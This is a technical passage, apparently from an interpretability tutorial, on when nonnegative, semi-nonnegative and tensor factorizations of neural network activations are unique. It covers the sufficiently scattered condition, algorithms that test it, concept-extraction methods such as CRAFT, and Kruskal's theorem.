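Most SAE latents are nonnegative as well as sparse, but most recovery theorems for sparse data ignore the signs of the coefficients. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) does use them. It writes a matrix X with no negative entries as a product DZ, where D and Z also have no negative entries. Lee and Seung popularized the method in 1999, when they factorized photographs of faces and found atoms that looked like noses, ears and eyes. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, link this interpretability to uniqueness, which NMF has under suitable conditions.

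### A cone around the data

When the codes are nonnegative, every activation lies in the cone of the atoms, the set of all their combinations with nonnegative coefficients. If the m atoms are linearly independent, this cone has m edges, one along each atom. Since D has no negative entries, the cone must lie inside the nonnegative orthant, the set of vectors without negative coordinates. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) point out in *Theorems on Positive Data* that the factorization is unique exactly when only one cone with m edges contains the data and lies inside the orthant.

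Usually many cones fit. For the points (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the first section, one edge can lie anywhere between (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the other anywhere between (0, 1) and (1, 3).

Uniqueness requires zeros in both factors, in the right places. Write DZ as d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …, where rⱼ is row j of Z. If d₁ is nonzero in every coordinate where d₂ is, then for small ε

d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = (d₁ − εd₂)r₁ + d₂(r₂ + εr₁),

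and the right-hand side is another nonnegative factorization. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use this argument to show that in a unique factorization no atom's support can contain another's. The same holds for the rows of Z. A strict hierarchy, such as a Labrador component that is active only when the dog component is, therefore rules out uniqueness. We can subtract a little of the Labrador row from the dog row and tilt the Labrador atom toward the dog atom to compensate.

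With two components, these support conditions are also sufficient. With more, they aren't, and we need to know how widely the codes spread.

### Separability

The codes are separable if every component appears alone in at least one activation, meaning that for each j some column of Z is a positive multiple of the coordinate vector eⱼ. The cone generated by the codes, cone(Z), is then the whole nonnegative orthant in m dimensions. In satellite imaging, separability means each material fills at least one pixel by itself. Topic modelers apply the same condition to words, requiring each topic to have an "anchor word" that no other topic uses.

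Separability makes fitting easy because the atoms are among the data points, up to scale. If the coefficients in each code sum to one, then by the triangle inequality no activation is longer than the longest atom, so the longest activation is an atom. The successive projection algorithm records this atom, removes its direction from all the data, and repeats until it has m atoms. It works even if the atoms have negative entries.

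A plain NMF is unique if its codes and the transpose of its dictionary are both separable. The second condition means that each atom has a coordinate in which it alone is nonzero. Separable codes alone are not enough. The dictionary D′ from the first section has separable codes, but D fits the same three points.

In a TopK SAE with k = 40, latents normally never appear alone, so separability fails by design.

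### The sufficiently scattered condition

The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) replaces the orthant with a smaller cone. Let e be the vector of m ones, and let

C = {z : eᵀz ≥ √(m − 1)·‖z‖}.

This is the widest circular cone around e that fits inside the nonnegative orthant. In the version that Gillis and Luce use, Z satisfies the SSC if

1. cone(Z) contains C, and
2. every nonzero vector q with qᵀZ ≥ 0 and eᵀq = ‖q‖ is a multiple of a coordinate vector.

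Rescaling each code so that its coefficients sum to one places the codes in a simplex, which is a triangle for m = 3 and a tetrahedron for m = 4. The intersection of C with the simplex is the simplex's inscribed ball, which has center e/m and radius 1/√(m(m − 1)) and touches each face at the face's center. The first part of the SSC requires the convex hull of the rescaled codes to contain this ball. The second part allows the hull's boundary to touch the ball only at the centers of the simplex's faces.

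Since the ball touches every face, each face must contain some codes, and those codes have one coefficient equal to zero. Each row of Z needs at least m − 1 zeros. Fu and colleagues report in their tutorial that random codes with that many zeros per row satisfied the SSC with very high probability.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2014 that if Z and Dᵀ both satisfy the SSC and m = rank(X), the NMF is essentially unique. The proof uses the fact that any other factorization has the form Z′ = BZ and D′ = DB⁻¹ for some invertible matrix B. Let bᵢ be row i of B and gᵢ column i of B⁻¹, and let βᵢ and γᵢ be the sums of their entries.

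- Z′ is nonnegative, so bᵢᵀZ ≥ 0. The first part of the SSC is equivalent to saying that any such vector satisfies ‖bᵢ‖ ≤ βᵢ.
- D′ is nonnegative, so the SSC for Dᵀ gives ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ γᵢ in the same way.
- BB⁻¹ is the identity, so bᵢᵀgᵢ = 1. Hence βᵢγᵢ ≥ ‖bᵢ‖‖gᵢ‖ ≥ 1.
- The m products βᵢγᵢ add up to eᵀB⁻¹Be = m, so each equals 1 and ‖bᵢ‖ = βᵢ.

By the second part of the SSC, each bᵢ is then a multiple of a coordinate vector, so B only reorders and rescales the components. (For arrays with three or more indices, *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) develops a related condition.)

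### Three components and six codes

Let m = 3, and let the codes be the six permutations of (1 − t, t, 0) for some t between 0 and ½. Separability requires t = 0, because otherwise every code has two active components.

To check the SSC, we compare the hull of the six codes with the circle inscribed in the triangle. The hull is a hexagon formed by cutting off each corner of the triangle where a coefficient exceeds 1 − t. The circle has center (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and radius 1/√6. Its closest point to the first corner is (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), so no coefficient on the circle exceeds ⅔. The hexagon therefore contains the circle exactly when 1 − t ≥ ⅔, or t ≤ ⅓. At t = ⅓, the cuts touch the circle at (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) and its permutations, which violates the second part of the SSC. So the SSC holds for t < ⅓ and fails for t ≥ ⅓.

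Laurberg and colleagues study this example with D = Zᵀ, so that both factors satisfy the SSC or neither does. They find a second solution using the matrix

Q = ⅓ × [−1 2 2; 2 −1 2; 2 2 −1],

which is its own inverse. It replaces each coefficient z by ⅔ − z.

| t | Code (1 − t, t, 0) | Code after applying Q | Separable | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | yes | yes |
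| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (−0.13, 0.47, 0.67) | no | yes |
| ⅓ | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0, 0.33, 0.67) | no | no |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.07, 0.27, 0.67) | no | no |

The new codes become nonnegative at exactly t = ⅓, where uniqueness ends. At that value, the other factorization has the same six codes but assigns them to different activations. If component 1 is strongest and component 3 is absent for an activation in one factorization, component 3 is strongest and component 1 is absent in the other, so a researcher would describe that activation in opposite ways depending on which factorization they used.

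For t between 0 and ⅓, the factorization is unique even though X = ZᵀZ has no zero entries, so uniqueness depends on zeros in the factors rather than in the data. The SSC is not necessary for uniqueness. If D is the identity matrix, the same six codes give a unique NMF for every t below ½, because a separable Dᵀ compensates for the codes being less spread out.

The same calculation works for m components, where the largest coefficient on the inscribed ball is 2/m. Suppose that every code has k nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1/k, and that every support of size k occurs. The hull is then the part of the simplex where no coefficient exceeds 1/k, so the SSC holds exactly when k < m/2 (for m ≥ 3). With 768 components, the SSC would hold up to k = 383, whereas separability would fail for every k above 1. Having 40 active components per activation therefore doesn't by itself rule out the SSC,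 although real activations don't use every combination of components.

### Choosing the smallest dictionary

The theorem for plain NMF requires zeros in the dictionary as well as in the codes. In satellite imaging, the atoms are the spectra of materials, which often have no zeros at all. Craig proposed a remedy in 1994: among all simplices that contain the data, choose the one with the smallest volume. Minimum-volume NMF solves

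minimize det(DᵀD) subject to X = DZ, Z ≥ 0, and coefficients that sum to one in each code.

Two groups proved in 2015 that this recovers D and Z if D has full column rank and Z satisfies the SSC. The atoms can be dense and can have negative entries.

The sum-to-one constraint suits materials that share a pixel, but concepts in an activation need not add up to a fixed total. Rescaling the data can enforce this constraint when D is nonnegative, but not when D has negative entries. The criterion that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017 instead requires each row of Z to sum to one. This is the criterion that selected D′ for the three points in the first section. Any factorization whose components are all used can meet its constraint by rescaling its atoms. If Z′ = BZ is another solution, the rows of B sum to one, and the SSC implies that each row has length at most one. The rest of the proof uses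 the same determinant argument as for Hu and Huang's signed codes.

In the exact case, minimizing det(DᵀD) is equivalent to maximizing det(ZZᵀ), the volume of the codes. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses the second form and shows it is identifiable under the same condition.

The six-code example shows that the SSC can't be relaxed in general. Q preserves volume and the new codes still sum to one, so from t = ⅓ on, the dictionaries D and DQ have equal volume. No criterion based on volume can then identify the true one. With two components, the SSC is the same as separability, which is why the minimum-area fit to the three points returns D′ even if D generated them.

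### How much noise the guarantee tolerates

Exact factorizations don't occur in practice, and the SSC alone doesn't give a usable error bound, because for any noise level, some data satisfy the SSC by a smaller margin. For example, the six codes satisfy it at t = 0.33, but moving each code by less than 0.005 gives t = ⅓, where the rival dictionary fits exactly.

Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) therefore add a margin to the condition in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. Their p-SSC requires cone(Z) to contain every nonnegative z with eᵀz ≥ p‖z‖. At p = 1 this is separability, and as p rises toward √(m − 1) it approaches the ordinary SSC. For three components that limit is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the six codes with t = 0.2 satisfy the p-SSC for p ≥ 1.23.

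Suppose that each code sums to one, that noise moves each activation by at most ε, and that the fitted dictionary is the smallest one that reconstructs every activation to within ε. If p < √(m − 1) and ε is small enough, the fitted atoms match the true ones with an error that shrinks like √ε. If the codes are nearly separable, with p − 1 at most a constant divided by m, the error bound is instead the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term proportional to p − 1.

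These theorems settle a long-standing open problem, but the noise they allow is tiny when there are many components. In the general theorem, the limit on ε is a constant times

(min{q, √2} − 1)² · σ · q²/(p²·m^4.5),

where q² = m − p² and σ is the smallest singular value of D. For 768 unit-length atoms, this is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ times the constant, even at the most favorable p. The limit for nearly separable codes is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ times another constant. Barbarino and colleagues don't specify either constant, so we can't turn these into actual thresholds, but reconstruction errors on the scale of current SAEs are almost certainly far outside them. These are worst-case guarantees, and the method may tolerate much more noise on typical data.

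### When only some components are unique

A researcher who relies on one component may not need the others to be unique. Gillis and Rajkó call an atom identifiable if every exact NMF with the same number of components contains it, up to scale. When m = rank(X), two conditions on a known factorization are enough to prove this for atom j:

- At least one activation uses atom j alone.
- The coordinates in which atom j is zero form a submatrix of D with rank m − 1.

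For example, suppose the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2), and each is its own atom. The first atom is zero in the last two coordinates, where the others are (2, 1) and (2, 2). These two vectors are linearly independent, so they have rank 2 and the first atom is identifiable. The other two atoms aren't identifiable, because the second activation is the first plus (0, 2, 0, 2, 1) and the third is the first plus (0, 0, 2, 2, 2). A dictionary with the first atom and these two remainders therefore fits just as well.

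If we delete the fifth coordinate, the rank falls to 1 and the first atom is no longer identifiable. The atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) now reproduce all three activations, with the first activation, previously a pure instance of one component, written as the sum of two.

Once a test has identified some atoms, applying it only to activations that cannot contain them can sometimes identify more. The remaining problem has fewer components, so its rank condition is different. Gillis and Rajkó also prove a version that replaces the rank condition with a comparison between the zeros of atom j and those of m − 1 independent activations.

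Applied to 9,394 news documents with 19,528 distinct words, the first test proved that all the topics in the fitted model were unique for every number of topics from 1 to 100. This result applies to the matrix DZ that each model reconstructs. The original word counts have rank at least 800, so none of these models fits them exactly.

All of these results depend on zeros in a nonnegative dictionary, because the lower bound at zero constrains the atoms. Atoms with negative entries don't have this bound.

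### Signed activations

Transformer activations usually have both positive and negative entries, so plain NMF can't represent them without preprocessing, which may distort their geometry, according to Barez and colleagues. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) keeps Z nonnegative but leaves D free. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it with a sparsity penalty to find concepts in models that process both images and text. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the MLP layers of language models, which transform each token's vector separately. According to Barez and colleagues, semi-NMF features have been competitive with SAE features in small evaluations, but researchers have made few systematic comparisons at large scale.

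Semi-NMF with two or more components is never unique without a further criterion. For any invertible matrix B with nonnegative entries, BZ is still nonnegative and DB⁻¹ is an acceptable dictionary. For example, adding half of one row of Z to another always gives a new solution. The row-sum version of minimum-volume NMF supplies such a criterion, and under the SSC it has only one solution.

Dorrell and colleagues break them with a penalty on the size of the codes and weights. Their model is an autoencoder with an affine encoder z = W₁x + b₁, a decoder x = W₂z + b₂, and latents that must be nonnegative on every activation. Among all such models that reconstruct the data perfectly, training minimizes

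average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

where the norms of W₁ and W₂ are the square roots of the sums of their squared entries. Suppose that m sources generated the data through x = Ds, where D has full column rank and m < n. The sources can take either sign. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimal model recovers them if and only if they are "tightly scattered". Recovery means that each latent depends on at most one source and every source has a latent.

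To define tight scattering, subtract each source's mean and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. Let aⱼ be the distance of source j's minimum from zero, V the covariance matrix of the sources, and G = DᵀD. Define

cⱼ² = (Vⱼⱼ + aⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)/(λGⱼⱼ),

Fᵢⱼ = λcᵢcⱼGᵢⱼ − λ(G⁻¹)ᵢⱼ − Vᵢⱼ.

The diagonal entries of F equal aⱼ². When F is positive definite, the points with xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 therefore form an ellipsoid that just touches each plane xⱼ = ±aⱼ. The sources are tightly scattered if their convex hull contains this ellipsoid and the hull's boundary meets the ellipsoid only where the ellipsoid touches those planes.

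The ellipsoid comes from the penalty for keeping latents nonnegative. A latent that encodes the mixture wᵀs needs an offset as large as the mixture's most negative value, and the penalty includes the square of that offset. A solution that mixes sources can be better only if this square is smaller than wᵀFw for some w. If the hull contains the ellipsoid, no such w exists.

For two uncorrelated sources with perpendicular unit-length atoms and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the ellipsoid is the unit circle. If the pairs of source values fill the square with corners (±1, ±1), the hull contains the circle and the model recovers the sources. If they fill the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the hull doesn't contain the circle. Latents rotated by 45 degrees then need an offset of only 0.71 instead of 1, so the optimum mixes the sources. If the values fill the unit disc, the hull's boundary is the circle,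 and every rotation gives the same objective value.

Unlike the SSC, tight scattering depends on the dictionary. A positive cosine between two atoms stretches the ellipse along (1, 1), so the hull must reach farther in that direction. A positive correlation between the sources has the opposite effect. In Dorrell and colleagues' simulations, changing only the angle between the atoms could switch the optimal model from separating the sources to mixing them, or the reverse.

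They describe this as the first condition for semi-NMF that is both necessary and sufficient, so failing it would be conclusive, unlike failing the SSC. But the condition concerns the true sources, which researchers don't have, and a model that differs from a standard SAE. Its encoder has no ReLU, and its quadratic penalty doesn't favor sparse codes the way a penalty on the sum of the coefficients does.

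### No more components than dimensions

The main obstacle to using these theorems in interpretability is the number of components. Each of the full-recovery theorems above requires D to have full column rank, which is impossible when m > n. With 768-dimensional activations, the theorems cover at most 768 components, or 767 under tight scattering, while the running example has 4,096.

The SSC itself requires this restriction. If Dᵀ satisfies the SSC, its n columns generate a cone with nonempty interior in m dimensions. They must therefore span all m dimensions, which requires n ≥ m. Minimum-volume NMF fails because DᵀD is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank at most 768, so its determinant is zero for every dictionary and the criterion can't distinguish one dictionary from another.

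The proofs also assume that an invertible matrix links any two factorizations. Laurberg and colleagues show how this fails with the matrix

X = [1 1 0 0; 1 0 1 0; 0 1 0 1; 0 0 1 1],

which has rank 3 because its first and last rows add up to the same vector as its middle rows. With four components, we can take X itself as the dictionary and the identity as the codes, or the identity as the dictionary and X as the codes. No invertible matrix connects the two, since one dictionary has rank 3 and the other has rank 4. The first factorization even has separable codes, the most favorable case in this section, and is still not unique.

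The codes of an SAE with 4,096 latents could satisfy the SSC, because the condition on Z doesn't involve n. A positive test would therefore be easy to misread as proof that the overcomplete dictionary is unique.

A researcher could stay within the limit by fitting fewer components or by factorizing the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, which usually number several times n. They could also select activations whose codes together use at most 768 linearly independent atoms and apply a theorem to those activations alone. This would rule out only alternative decompositions that use equally few atoms on the same activations, and another SAE with 4,096 atoms could use more.

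## Testing whether a nonnegative factorization is unique

The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) requires the cone of the codes to contain a certain circular cone. With three components, we can check this by drawing a triangle, but with more, we need an algorithm. Gillis and Luce published an exact algorithm, which they believe is the first. It takes a nonnegative code matrix Z with m rows, one per component, and works in two steps.

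### A linear test and a search

The circular cone touches each face of the nonnegative orthant along a single ray. On the face where component i is zero, this ray runs along e − eᵢ, the vector with a zero in position i and ones everywhere else. If the codes satisfy the SSC, their cone contains all m of these vectors. The first step is therefore to solve Zy = e − eᵢ for nonnegative weights y, for each i. Each of these m problems is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If any has no solution, the SSC fails and the algorithm stops.

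The second step looks for a violation directly. As in the uniqueness proof for NMF, the SSC means that any x with xᵀZ ≥ 0 and entries that sum to one has length at most one, with equality only for the coordinate vectors. The algorithm therefore solves

maximize ‖x‖ subject to x₁ + … + x_m = 1 and Zᵀx ≥ 0.

The coordinate vectors always satisfy the constraints, so the maximum is at least one. The first part of the SSC fails if the maximum is greater than one, and the second part fails if the maximum is one but some other vector also attains it. Gillis and Luce detect the second case by requesting m + 1 solutions from the solver, one more than the number of coordinate vectors.

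At t = 0.4, the six permutations of (1 − t, t, 0) from the previous section pass the first step but fail the second. Adding (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), as the first step requires, and the other two faces work the same way. The second step fails because x = (−0.5, 0.75, 0.75) sums to one and has a nonnegative inner product with all six codes, but has length 1.17. The first step checks only the points where the inscribed circle touches the triangle's sides, and the codes' hull leaves out parts of the circle near the corners.

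### Why the search is slow

The vectors x that satisfy the constraints form a polytope. Length is convex, so its maximum over the polytope is at a corner. But many corners can be local maxima, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with m. Maximizing a convex function over a polytope is NP-hard in general, and so is checking the SSC. One sufficiently long x proves that the condition fails, but proving that it holds requires showing that no corner is that long.

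Gillis and Luce use the commercial solver Gurobi, which needs a finite range for each variable. The first step gives an upper limit of 1, because e − eᵢ is in the cone and so its product with x, which is 1 − xᵢ, can't be negative. The lower limit can be −1, because if xᵢ is below −1, moving x toward eᵢ until that entry reaches −1 gives another allowed vector whose length is still greater than one.

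Gurobi then uses branch and bound. Within a box of possible values, it replaces each square xᵢ² with linear bounds and solves the resulting linear program. If this shows that ‖x‖ can't exceed one in the box, Gurobi discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process on each part. When all entries are between 0 and 1, for example, each xᵢ² is at most xᵢ, so the squares sum to at most one. Any x with ‖x‖ > 1 must therefore have a negative entry. There are about 1,000 sign patterns for 10 components and 34 million for 25, but Gurobi can often discard many of them together.

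### Running times and timeouts

Gillis and Luce tested random codes with k active components each. The table shows the average time in seconds over 20 matrices with ten codes per component, with the number of runs that reached the five-minute limit in parentheses.

| Components | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.7 | – |
| 15 | 1.7 | 26 | 127 | 301 (20) | 271 (18) |
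| 20 | 3.2 | 293 (16) | 301 (20) | 300 (20) | 300 (20) |

The search is slowest near the value of k where random codes stop satisfying the SSC. Much denser codes take almost no time because they fail the first step.

A matrix rarely passed the first step and then demonstrably failed the second. This happened five times in all the experiments with ten codes per component. It was more common with five codes per component, where it happened to 7 of the 20 matrices with eight components and k = 4.

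A timeout means that Gurobi found no violation before time ran out, which is more than the first step alone can establish. The timings give some support to Gillis and Luce's view that the SSC probably holds after a timeout. With 20 components, five codes per component and k = 8, 16 runs timed out and the other four found violations. The average time was 240 seconds, which the 16 timeouts alone account for, so the solver must have found the four violations almost immediately. But a run would also time out if a violation existed and was hard to find, and no run in this setting proved that the SSC holds.

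### Five satellite and aerial images

Gillis and Luce also fitted minimum-volume NMF to five hyperspectral images, which record the light from each pixel at more than 150 wavelengths. Each component represents a material.

| Image | Components | Zeros in Z | First step | SSC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 3 | 40% | fails | fails | 0.0 |
| Terrain | 4 | 40% | passes | fails | 2 |
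| Jasper Ridge | 4 | 45% | passes | holds | 0.5 |
| Urban | 6 | 50% | passes | holds | 9 |
| San Diego airport | 7 | 53% | passes | holds | 14 |

For the last three images, the fitted D and Z are the only minimum-volume factorization of the product DZ. The result doesn't cover the original image, which differs from DZ by noise. It also doesn't show that the plain NMF of DZ is unique, because Gillis and Luce tested only Z.

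### Cheaper checks

Barbarino and colleagues provide another linear test. The line from the center of the simplex to each corner leaves the inscribed ball at one point, and the codes' hull must contain all m of these points. With three components, the points are (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) and its permutations. At t = 0.4, no code has a coefficient above 0.6, so this test rejects the example that passed Gillis and Luce's first step.

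Passing both linear tests doesn't prove that the SSC holds. Suppose the codes are exactly the three points near the corners and the three points where the circle touches the sides. They pass both tests, but their hull is a hexagon inside the circle.

A local search can find violations when m is too large for branch and bound. We start from any allowed x, find the allowed y that maximizes xᵀy, replace x with y, and repeat. Each round solves a linear program and never shortens x. If the search reaches a vector of length above one from any starting point, the SSC fails. Fu and colleagues also used a heuristic for this maximization problem before Gillis and Luce's exact method.

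No faster exact check for matrices seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* gives an exact algorithm based on linear programs, but that algorithm computes a different quantity and applies to arrays with three or more indices.

### Concepts from convolutional networks

These tests suit image classifiers because many convolutional networks end each block with a ReLU, which makes the activations nonnegative. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) factors these activations one class at a time. It takes random crops of the images that the network assigns to a class and resizes them to the network's input size. At a chosen layer, it averages each channel over all positions, which gives one activation vector per crop. NMF then produces 25 atoms, and the crops with the largest coefficients illustrate each atom. If an atom is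 hard to interpret, *CRAFT* takes the 10 percent of crops with the largest coefficients for that atom and factors their activations at an earlier layer.

To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply its coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and record how much the network's output varies. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". Another NMF of the same activations might contain neither concept, so this explanation depends on which factorization the solver returned.

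Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of uniqueness, but they are reassured by the low variance between runs. This is weak evidence because the experiment they cite measured how the network's output changed as they removed or restored concepts, which doesn't directly test whether the atoms agree between runs. Their solver also starts from a solution initialized with a singular value decomposition, so repeated runs on the same activations start from nearly the same point.

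The concepts can still be useful. In a task with huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's answers 1.53 times as accurately as people who had seen no explanations. The ratio for the best heatmap method was 1.34. In a harder task with two species of fox, CRAFT's ratio was 0.87, meaning that people who had studied its explanations did worse than people who had seen none.

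Later methods have kept the same factorization. Roberts (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, uses concepts of this kind to explain why a model is uncertain. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, also use 25 concepts but add a penalty when the network's predictions on DZ differ from its predictions on the original activations. They tried 5 to 50 concepts and found that using more than 25 did little to better account for the network's predictions. They argue that the penalty helps single out useful concepts, but both the penalty and the reconstruction error depend only on the product DZ, so they can't favor one factorization of that product over another.

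Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare pairs of networks using 10 concepts per class. They recognize that a factorization might merge a dog's ears and snout into one concept for one network and separate them for another, so in addition to matching concepts, they try to predict one network's concept coefficients from the other network's full activations. This test doesn't depend on the second network's factorization, but it still depends on the first's. For example, they found that a small vision transformer couldn't reproduce a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting barbells. If the ResNet's factorization isn't unique, another equally good one might not contain that concept.

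### Vision transformers

Kondapaneni and colleagues use semi-NMF instead of NMF for vision transformers, whose activations can be negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* uses semi-NMF with 20 concepts for each word studied. Bhusal and colleagues restrict their method to convolutional networks and say that extending it to transformers is non-trivial.

The SSC test applies to semi-NMF only when combined with a criterion such as minimum volume. The multimodal framework instead penalizes the sum of the coefficients and limits the length of the atoms. If its codes passed the SSC test, its concepts would give the only minimum-volume factorization of the reconstruction, but the original fitting problem might still have other solutions.

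### Running the test on a set of concepts

The CRAFT paper, Kondapaneni and colleagues' paper, and the main text of the FACE paper report no SSC test of their concepts. Someone may have run one elsewhere, but it isn't standard practice. The full-rank requirement, which rules out the SAE in the running example, can be met here because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, far more than the 25 concepts per class. But the test has to treat each class separately, because combining the concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would make an overcomplete dictionary of 25,000 atoms.

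A practitioner could proceed as follows:

1. Fit D and Z for one class, and check that DZ has rank m.
2. Set negligible coefficients to exactly zero, refit the others, and record the new reconstruction error. Without exact zeros the codes can't pass, because e − eᵢ can only be a combination of codes that don't use component i.
3. Fix the scale of the components. A minimum-volume criterion specifies the scale, for example by requiring each row of Z to sum to one.
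4. Check that each row of Z has at least m − 1 zeros, then run the two linear tests.
5. Run the local search from many starting points. If it finds no violation, run branch and bound.
6. For plain NMF, repeat steps 2 to 5 on Dᵀ, treating each channel's m weights as a code. Each of 25 concepts must then have zero weight in at least 24 channels.

The SSC can hold for one scaling of the components and fail for another. The six permutation codes satisfy it at t = 0.3. Tripling the first row of Z and dividing the first atom by three leaves the product unchanged, but the two codes without component 3 become (2.1, 0.3, 0) and (0.9, 0.7, 0). Both contain more of component 1 than of component 2, so no nonnegative combination of them gives (1, 1, 0), and the first step fails. For plain NMF, one scaling in which both factors pass is enough to prove uniqueness, so the practitioner can try several.

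Testing Kondapaneni and colleagues' 10 concepts should take only seconds. CRAFT uses 25 concepts, more than Gillis and Luce tried with random matrices, so the test will probably time out unless the codes are very sparse. Using more crops can help because, if the same atoms still fit, the added codes can only enlarge the cone.

If both factors pass, DZ has no other NMF with m components. If only Z passes, uniqueness is guaranteed only under the minimum-volume criterion, although Gillis and Rajkó's tests might still show that individual atoms are unique in plain NMF. A failed test does not rule out uniqueness.

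Even when both factors pass, the certificate applies to the reconstructed activations, which the network may classify differently from the originals. Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100 to 40 percent.

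## Tensor decompositions and Kruskal's condition

The theorems so far single out one factorization of a matrix by restricting its factors, for example by requiring zeros or nonnegative entries. A researcher may not need such restrictions with several recordings of the same tokens, such as twelve matrices from twelve layers of a network. If the same components appear in every matrix, differences in how their strengths change from matrix to matrix can tell them apart.

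### Rank-one terms

A three-way array, or tensor, is a stack of L matrices X₁, …, X_L of the same shape, called slices. For activations, each entry belongs to one activation dimension, one token and one slice. In the simplest arrays, those of rank one, each entry is a product of three numbers, taken from a vector over dimensions, a vector over tokens and a vector over slices. A canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, also known as CANDECOMP or PARAFAC, writes an array as a sum of m rank-one terms. Each term has an atom, a row of coefficients and a profile, which lists the component's strength in each slice. Every slice then has the form

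X_l = D diag(c_l) Z,

where diag(c_l) is the diagonal matrix of the m strengths in slice l. All slices share D and Z. Let C be the L × m matrix whose columns are the profiles. The decomposition is essentially unique if every other one with m terms differs only in the order of the terms and the scale of the three vectors in each.

### Two slices and an eigenvalue problem

With one slice, the dictionary DB and codes B⁻¹Z fit as well as D and Z for any invertible B. A second slice can remove this freedom. Suppose that D and Z are square and invertible, and that no component has zero strength in the first slice. Then

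X₂X₁⁻¹ = D diag(c₂) Z · Z⁻¹ diag(c₁)⁻¹ D⁻¹ = D diag(c₂/c₁) D⁻¹.

The atoms are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix we can compute from the data, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the components' strengths in the two slices. If all the ratios differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale. Because X₁ is invertible, any other decomposition with m components must also have an invertible dictionary, so its atoms are the same eigenvectors. When there are more dimensions or tokens than components, the same argument works within the subspaces that the atoms and the code rows span.

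The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the first section show the effect. With one slice, both the dictionary D, with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary D′, with atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3), fit these activations exactly. Now suppose the first component doubles in a second slice and the other stays the same.

| Generating dictionary | Activations in slice 2 | X₂X₁⁻¹ | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
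| D | (6, 1) and (2, 3) | [2 0; 0 1] | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| D′ | (6, 2) and (1, 3) | ⅛ × [17 −3; 3 7] | (3, 1) and (1, 3) |

We can tell from the eigenvectors which dictionary generated the data, without requiring the atoms or codes to be sparse or nonnegative. If both components had doubled, X₂ would equal 2X₁ and the second slice would add no information.

With more than two slices, the argument requires only that no two profiles be parallel. Rhodes (2013) also notes, in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*, that if some profiles are parallel, the data determine only the subspace spanned by each group of atoms with parallel profiles, not the individual atoms.

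Small errors in the activations can mix atoms whose ratios are nearly equal. If 768 components have ratios between 0.5 and 2, neighboring ratios are on average only 0.002 apart. The argument also holds only if the atoms are linearly independent, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary.

### Kruskal's theorem

In 1977, Kruskal proved a theorem that allows some dependence among the atoms. Let k_D and k_C be the Kruskal ranks of D and C, and k_Z that of the rows of Z. The decomposition is essentially unique if

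k_D + k_Z + k_C ≥ 2m + 2.

If the atoms are linearly independent and so are the code rows, then k_D = k_Z = m and the condition becomes k_C ≥ 2, which again means that no two profiles are parallel.

The four atoms (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1) from an earlier section have Kruskal rank 3. If we record enough tokens for the four rows of Z to be independent, the theorem requires 3 + 4 + k_C ≥ 10, so three slices are enough when every set of three profiles is independent. The array then determines all four atoms, even though they lie in only three dimensions. Two slices aren't enough, since *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Third-Order Tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) reports that Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient for four components when each factor matrix's Kruskal rank equals its ordinary rank.

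Rhodes's proof deletes components until the eigenvalue argument applies. Let g_D = m − k_D be the gap between the number of components and the Kruskal rank of D, and define g_Z and g_C similarly. Kruskal's condition is that the three gaps sum to at most m − 2. It is enough to prove the case where the sum is exactly m − 2.

1. Choose g_D + g_Z components of a rival decomposition, and keep only combinations of slices in which their strengths cancel. This removes them from the array.
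2. Remove the same number of original components by projecting out the atoms of g_Z of them and the code rows of g_D others.
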